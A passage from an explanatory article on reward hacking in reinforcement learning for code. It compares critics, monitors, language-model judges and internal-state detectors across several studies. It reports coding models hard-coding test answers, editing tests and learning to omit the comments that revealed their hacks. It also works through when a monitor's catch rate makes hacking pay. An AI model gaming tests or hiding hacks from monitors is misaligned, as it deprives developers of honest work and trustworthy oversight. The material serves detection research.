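RLAC used 2,000 problems, about 9% as many as the other two methods, and ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the unit-test method. It beat the unit-test method by less than a point with both models. Wu and colleagues report variation between repeated runs only for a separate experiment on biographies, so the saving in data and tests is better established than the gain in correctness.

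Training with AceCodeRM left the base model slightly worse, although it improved both models that Zhu and colleagues trained to compare AceCodeRM with CodeScaler. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to reward hacking, but a final result alone can't confirm that, and the other model improved slightly on average.

The critic has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds, while the share stayed above 39% for the critic that kept training. On one benchmark, the policy reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the other, a difference of about two problems.

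The biography experiment shows why the frozen critic's results can look better than they are. With the frozen critic, 82.5% of the facts in the biographies were correct, compared with 81.7% with the trained critic. But the biographies contained only 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic. The policy had become more accurate partly by saying less, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

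RLAC, at least in the form used for code, would not have stopped the copying in *Kevin*. Its critic can propose only inputs, and its validator compares only outputs. Copied PyTorch code gives the right output for every input, so even a perfect critic would find no input that fails. To catch the copying, the critic would have to propose "the program must contain its own kernel", and the validator would need a way to check that.

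The validator also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training. A critic can find a criterion that the developer forgot, but a reliable validator still has to check whether the program satisfies it.

### When the check becomes part of the reward

Developers may want to train on a second score that they find useful, but the score is then no longer independent. The same is true of any check that the policy is rewarded for passing during training.

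In the quality-plus-error example with an error correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of 16 programs by one score gives an average quality of 1.25 and an average gap of 0.87 between the two scores. Choosing by the sum of both scores raises the average quality to 1.37. But it also inflates both errors by an average of 0.89, so the average gap is zero and comparing the scores no longer reveals that both are too high.

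In 2025, researchers tested training that uses the output of a *monitor*, which labels each program as a hack or not. They trained Qwen3-4B on contest problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model's code replace the function that tested it. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 GRPO steps without a monitor, about 79% of its responses on the evaluation problems were hacks.

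The researchers then used monitors either to lower the reward of a flagged program (a *penalty*) or to leave the program out of the update (*screening*). With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and at 0.9% under screening. Screening was probably less effective because it only stops training from reinforcing a hack, while a penalty makes the hack less likely. The researchers could not explain why both models also solved more problems than one trained without the flaw.

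With an imperfect monitor, hacking can still earn more on average than failing honestly. In this experiment, a correct program earned 3.5 points and an honest failure earned 0.5. A hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. Training therefore continued to favour the hack on problems the policy couldn't solve.

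If the monitor catches a share $c$ of hacks and subtracts $p$ points for each, hacking earns less than an honest failure only when

$$3.5 - c\,p < 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{3}{c}$$

At a catch rate of 90%, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 points, and at 50% it has to exceed 6. But a larger penalty also takes more reward away from correct programs that the monitor wrongly flags. If it flags 10% of correct programs, a 4-point penalty lowers the average reward for correct programs by 0.4 points.

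The results fit this trade-off. More accurate monitors led to better coding performance, with a correlation of 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance, probably because it only leaves a wrongly flagged program out of the update, while a penalty trains the model against writing it.

The monitor's accuracy had a less regular effect on hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%, and the researchers found no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. One monitor labelled only about half of the responses correctly during training but flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection but considerably reduced coding performance, while two of the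 three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. A monitor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will prevent hacking, because accuracy counts missed hacks and false alarms together.

In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose. There were too few runs to tell whether training on the monitor's output caused the fall, but a developer can't assume a catch rate measured before training will last.

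A score gap used as a monitor would have the same weakness. Suppose it catches 80% of hacks before training, and the developer sets a penalty of 4 points under the same rewards. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.3 on average, less than an honest failure. If the catch rate drops below 75%, a hack earns more than an honest failure again. The number of alarms might also drop, which would look like an improvement. The developer would again have to check some of the unflagged programs to find out whether hacking had actually decreased.

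## Component reward models compared with tests, judges and internal monitors

A developer looking for reward hacks can also run extra tests, check whether the policy changed the test files, ask a language model to judge the code, or train a classifier on the policy's internal states. These detectors use different evidence, so they miss different hacks.

| Detector | What it examines | Extra cost | What it is likely to miss |
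|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Output on inputs that the policy has not seen | Running the code | Wrong methods that happen to suit all the test inputs |
| File-edit check | Changes to the test files | Almost none | Hacks inside the program itself |
| Static features | Known patterns in the final files, such as copied test answers | About a millisecond | Hacks without a known pattern |
| Language model judge | The task and the program, sometimes with the whole transcript | One reading by a language model, often with written reasoning | Hacks that depend on facts outside the text |
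| Internal monitor | Numbers the policy calculates while writing | A few milliseconds, plus labelled hacks for training | Kinds of hack missing from its training data |
| Component reward model | The task and the program, for one criterion | One reading, without written reasoning | Hacks that don't lower its criterion, and errors it shares with the trained score |

Researchers have measured tests, judges and internal monitors on labelled hacks, but those experiments did not include component reward models. Any comparison with component reward models therefore relies partly on reasoning from the evidence each detector uses.

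### Tests and judges against human review

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, a file-edit check and language model judges on 154 hard contest problems. The coding agents had ten minutes per problem and could read or change the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The judges read the problem and the final program but not the tests.

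Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, the three commercial agents hard-coded test answers in 22% to 44% of their programs. On the 145 unambiguous problems, the highest rate was 2.1%.

The researchers manually reviewed the 27 problems that a detector flagged and spot-checked some of the rest. A hack that every detector missed would therefore probably count as honest code, which makes all the detectors look somewhat better than they are.

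On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the reviewers confirmed only 12 hacks among the 308 programs used to test the judges. Based on the reported rates, about seven of these were on ambiguous problems, so the judges had only about five to detect on unambiguous ones. The task was also fairly easy, since contest programs are short, the problem statement is complete, and stored answers are visible in the code. Gabor and colleagues expect larger projects to be harder to judge.

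GPT-5, used as a judge, missed two hacks on ambiguous problems, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge could not see the test, so a program that deliberately returned the wrong answer to pass it looked like an ordinary bug. In one of GPT-5's false alarms, the program had calculated the right answer and hard-coded only the number of decimal places that the tests required.

Held-out tests added little to the judges' results, partly because honest programs can fail them, heuristics can pass them, and some hacks fail even the visible tests. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, only seven were hacks. The held-out cases also came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

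In later experiments with newer models, the researchers used only the GPT-5 judge. Held-out tests can still be a first filter that takes little compute, since no hard-coded program for an unambiguous problem passed them all. New test inputs that cover cases missing from the original collection might do better.

The file-edit check raised alarms only for Gemini, and every flagged program was correct. In most cases, Gemini had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In one case it had rewritten the script to remove the time limit, which the researchers counted as a hack even though the program also passed the original tests. A component correctness model would have correctly given that program a high score, because the hack was in another file.

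### Judging one transcript or several

Longer exchanges between a user and an agent are harder to judge. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on 517 such transcripts, which averaged 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each transcript to illustrate either one of 54 kinds of hack or harmless behaviour that resembled a hack, and three software engineers checked the transcripts. Of the 517, 268 contained a hack and 249 did not.

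The judges received either a single transcript or a group of up to ten, modelled on the groups in GRPO. GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a detection rate of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. The paper sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks found, but it defines the detection rate as a *macro F1 score*. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of hacks that raise an alarm):

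$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and harmless transcripts. A judge that labeled all 517 transcripts harmless would score about 33%, so 45% is weak.

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it judged them in groups of ten, probably because the harmless transcripts gave it honest attempts to compare with the others. Judges also named the kind of hack more accurately when 90% of a group was harmless than when 25% was. If the same holds during training, comparing attempts would work less well once hacks have spread through most groups.

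The judges were good at recognising changed tests but poor at recognising hacks that depended on context, such as misuse of tools or manipulation of code style. They often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it or the agent had openly described it. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges treated deliberately degenerate code as merely poor engineering. These errors resemble a reward model's response to a reassuring comment, so a judge isn't necessarily an independent check on a learned score.

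### Ranking hacks above honest code

Studies of detectors often report the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest program, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three hacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest programs score 0.5 and 0.2. The hack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The curve plots the share of hacks caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

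Preference accuracy is calculated in almost the same way as AUC, but on selected pairs of better and worse programs. A reward model with 94% preference accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't necessarily have an AUC of 0.94 as a hack detector, because hacks may differ from honest programs in other ways than the worse programs in those pairs differ from the better ones.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) put data from eleven public sources into a common format and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of the sources. Some examples came from tasks other than coding. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93%, and it flagged 3.5% of honest examples. GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of 0.817 and flagged 35% of honest examples.

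The four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long, tool-using transcripts, one of which was the collection by Deshpande and colleagues. Qwen 3.5 Flash still classified 80% of the transcripts from these two sources correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on the other source, it was right about at least 64% of the transcripts by Deshpande and colleagues. GPT-5.2's score of 45% on the same transcripts corresponds to an accuracy below 60%. The different prompts used in the two studies may explain much of this difference.

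A judge's performance also depends on what the transcript includes. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning, the AUC of a 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.779 to 0.849. On a smaller set of examples, the same change lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950.

They also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter judge on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the change on individual sources ranged from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140. A judge trained on free-form answers scored 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.587 before training. It had evidently learned features of its training data that didn't apply to the new format.

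A new source doesn't always contain a new kind of hack, so these results are only indirect evidence of transfer between kinds. The most direct evidence comes from the arithmetic puzzles in *Countdown-Code*, where a policy can rewrite the test. Judging by the example counts, these puzzles appear to make up the entire reward-tampering category. A judge trained without them reached an AUC of 0.999 on them. But the untrained judge already scored 0.969, and the training data included other cases of changed tests, so the hack was not entirely new.

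### Reading the policy's internal states

A judge has to read the code again after the policy has written it. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using numbers the policy has already calculated. A language model produces a long list of numbers at each layer for every token it writes. The paper's main monitor scores each token with a learned weighted sum of the numbers from two of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. It then averages the eight highest token scores, which takes about 3 milliseconds per program. The monitor can also produce a score before the program is complete.

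The researchers collected 173,561 attempts at contest problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and testing. The policy could edit the tests in some attempts but only its program in others. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the attempts using the original and final files and the results of hidden tests, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. The monitor therefore learned mainly to reproduce the judgments GPT-5.4 made with that information. In a blind check of 305 attempts, a human reviewer, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with 97% of the labels.

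The labels counted attempted hacks whether or not they succeeded, which made a large difference when the policy could edit the tests. Monitors trained on attempts recognised them with AUCs of 0.962 to 0.998. Monitors trained only on successful hacks had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650, so some ranked most attempted hacks below honest programs. A gap between two component scores can also miss failed hacks, because they may not raise the trained score at all.

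Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each of 239 unseen problems that had both hacks and honest attempts, and took the mean. This prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising problems that invite hacking. The table gives the mean AUCs and the share of hacks caught when a single threshold for all problems flags 1% of honest attempts.

| Detector | Mean per-problem AUC | Hacks caught at 1% false alarms | Extra time |
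|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as an untrained judge | 0.785 | 68% | 35.7 ms |
| 22 static features of the final files | 0.985 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Internal states, read during writing | 0.987 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Internal states, read after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 91% | 30.8 ms |
| Internal states during writing, plus static features | 0.997 | 99% | 8.4 ms |

For the fourth row, the model rereads the final files, then reads a question about whether it responded truthfully and the fixed answer "Yes". A classifier then uses the model's internal states at the end of that text.

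Static features, such as deleted test cases or expected outputs copied into the program, detected hacks almost as well as internal states, as measured by AUC. Combining the two raised the AUC by 0.012 over static features alone, but it raised the share of hacks caught from 75% to 99%. AUC covers every threshold, so a small difference in AUC near 1 can accompany a large difference in hacks caught at the threshold a developer would use. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real depends on how common hacks are.

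The untrained judge had an AUC of 0.995 when the tests were read-only and the main hack was storing their answers. When the policy could edit the tests, the judge's AUC was only 0.672, so it was much worse at recognising weakened tests.

### How far the results generalise

The prompts encouraged the behaviour that the monitors were meant to detect by telling the policy to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The prompt for read-only tests also said that printing the expected answers was acceptable. As a result, 93% of the hacks in that setting contained a comment naming the shortcut. When the researchers removed this encouragement, the share of attempts that were hacks fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 out of 4,000. The monitors based on internal states, which were not retrained, caught 70% to 87% of these hacks and flagged at most 0.4% of honest attempts. This is encouraging, although the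 37 hacks came from only ten problems.

The method also worked on a second 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the combined monitor reached an AUC of 0.987. But the static features alone reached 0.995, since nearly all of Llama's hacks were edits to the tests. The researchers had to train new monitors for Llama because weights learned from one network's internal states don't apply to another network. Both models solved contest problems in at most three short rounds, so the figure of 0.997 is weak evidence about a much larger agent that works on a real project for hours. Developers who use a model through another company's service usually can't read its internal states.

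The monitors transferred unevenly between kinds of hack. Monitors trained only on attempts with editable tests, where most hacks changed the tests, detected stored answers with an AUC of 0.592 to 0.959, depending on how they combined the token scores. Adding examples of stored answers to the training data raised every version to at least 0.995. A monitor of this kind therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of hack to detect it reliably.

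Jiang and colleagues also used the monitors as penalties in reinforcement learning. In one comparison, they trained ten pairs of policies with different random seeds, penalizing one policy in each pair with an internal monitor and the other with the question about honesty. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus ten times the monitor's suspicion score. After 360 steps, neither group cheated, but the policies trained with the internal monitor passed honestly in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 2.2% for the others. The policies trained with the honesty question produced no program in 90% of their attempts, probably because the penalty for honest code had become larger than the reward for passing.

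The internal monitor did better in this comparison, but both monitors had learned from an earlier, incomplete set of labels. When the researchers retrained the honesty monitor on the full set, its policies continued to write programs and passed honestly in 26.2% of attempts late in training, compared with 19.9% for a newer internal monitor. The difference was not statistically significant. The ten pairs therefore suggest that the internal monitor worked better with incomplete labels, but they don't show that it is the better training signal in general.

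A penalty based on word frequencies in the code failed because the policy learned to leave out the comments that had revealed its hacks. Hacks eventually made up 46% of the programs that passed in training. Component reward models also take comments as input, so training on their scores could cause the same problem.

### Checking a large training run

A detector's speed and false-alarm rate matter because training runs can be very large. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam, a model built for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. If nearly all the attempts in such a run were honest, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about a million of them. At the speeds in the table above, the combined monitor would need about 230 hours on one graphics processor,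 and the untrained judge about 990. Both times would be longer for a larger model with longer transcripts.

Reflection AI also lists Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark among the outside evaluations of Beam done before release. That benchmark doesn't show what happened during training.

A developer can save compute by running light checks on every attempt and more demanding ones on a selection. The protection that takes the least compute is to grade each program in a separate process with clean copies of the test files, so that many edits to the tests have no effect on the grade. A language model can then judge only the programs that pass. If only passing programs earn a reward, this is enough to check most undeserved rewards, but it misses failed attempts at hacking. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 7% of the attempts that failed read-only tests were failed hacks, which could be an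 early sign of what the policy is learning.

For a smaller sample of tasks, the judge can compare all the attempts in a training group. These attempts address the same task, which should make an unusual method easier to recognise than in the separate scenarios by Deshpande and colleagues. As with score gaps, the sample should include some groups without alarms.

### Where a component score adds information

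When code can run and the developer can calculate the right answer, execution is better evidence of correctness than a learned score. To test a program that finds the second-largest distinct number, a developer could run it on a thousand random lists and compare its outputs with those of a simple, trusted program. Program E, which stores four answers, would fail almost immediately, whatever comments it contained. A correctness model only predicts the result of such a test, and false claims in the code reduced the accuracy of even the largest Themis model, by Paul and colleagues. The developer can also measure speed and memory use directly.

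Component scores are more useful when the code can't run. Suppose a policy changes one function in a large Rust project that depends on a private database. The developer may have no working test and no expected outputs to search for in the code. A correctness model can still score the function and compare it with what the reference policy wrote for the same task. A language model judge can do this too, and can give reasons for a reviewer to check, but writing them out takes more computing time. If the model's and the judge's assessments differ, the function is a good candidate for a developer to set up and test.

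Security is the clearest case of a quality that ordinary tests do not measure. Program F, described earlier, returns the right number but passes the user's input to a system command. It passes any test that checks only its output on harmless inputs, and it leaves the test files unchanged. If an internal monitor was trained on stored answers and weakened tests, its training data may have included nothing like it. A security model should give it a low score. For known weaknesses, the developer can also confirm the problem by running an attack, such as an input that contains a second command.

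A security model learns from examples of safe and unsafe code, so no one has to label program F as a hack first. This is an advantage over an internal monitor when the policy finds a new exploit that makes the code less secure. But because the model learns to recognize unsafe code rather than hacks, a low score doesn't establish that there was a hack. A judge can look for signs of one in the program and transcript, such as an attempt to get around the task.

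The case for a readability score is weaker, because even the largest Themis model did only slightly better than guessing on readability pairs from an unfamiliar source. A falling score could justify having people read a sample of the programs, but a steady score would be weak evidence that the code was still easy to maintain.
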